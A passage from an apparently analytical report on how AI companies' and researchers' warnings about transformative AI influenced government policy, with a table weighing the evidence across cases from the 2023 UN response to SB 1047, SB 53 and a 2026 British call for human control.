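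The companies also have more ordinary access. Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency. She called this a clear conflict of interest. His appointment shows Anthropic wanted influence over governments, but nothing yet connects it to the Manchester Compact.

Some politicians think AI policy should not depend on whether AI companies' warnings are sincere. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the former minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence after AI researchers warned of catastrophe. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw the warnings as marketing before a stock market listing. "Either way," he wrote, "governments must now step in."

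The table rates the evidence that belief in transformative AI changed each policy, not whether the policy was wise.

| Case | Whose belief | Which way it pushed | Strength of the evidence | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN response to the extinction statement, 2023 | Signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis | Towards global governance of AI | Strong for Guterres's words, weak for what the UN did | Worldwide attention to ChatGPT and existing UN plans |
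| Bletchley summit and Britain's AI institute, 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Hogarth | Towards testing advanced models, but not towards binding law | Fairly strong | Sunak's wish for a leading British role after Brexit |
| US chip controls, 2022 to 2025 | Officials and analysts more than company leaders; later Amodei | Towards withholding chips from China | Moderate for the January 2025 rule, weak for 2022 | Military rivalry with China |
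| SB 1047, 2024 | The Center for AI Safety, Hinton and Musk for it; OpenAI's leaders against | Towards strict duties for future models; its supporters lost | Strong for the drafting; the belief did not prevent the veto | Growth and jobs, for the veto |
| SB 53, 2025 | Many of the same supporters, with Anthropic | Towards openness about catastrophic risks | Moderate | The law cost companies little |
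| Federal limits on state laws, 2025 to 2026 | Altman and Brockman for a single federal law; Amodei against the ten-year ban | In opposite directions | Weak for the 2025 vote, stronger for Hickenlooper's proposed ban | States' rights, child safety and public opinion |
| Britain's call for human control, 2026 | The AI Security Institute, with Amodei and Hassabis | Towards an international agreement on human control | Strong for the warning about self-improvement, weak for the G20 plan | Cyberattacks and Burnham's diplomatic aims |
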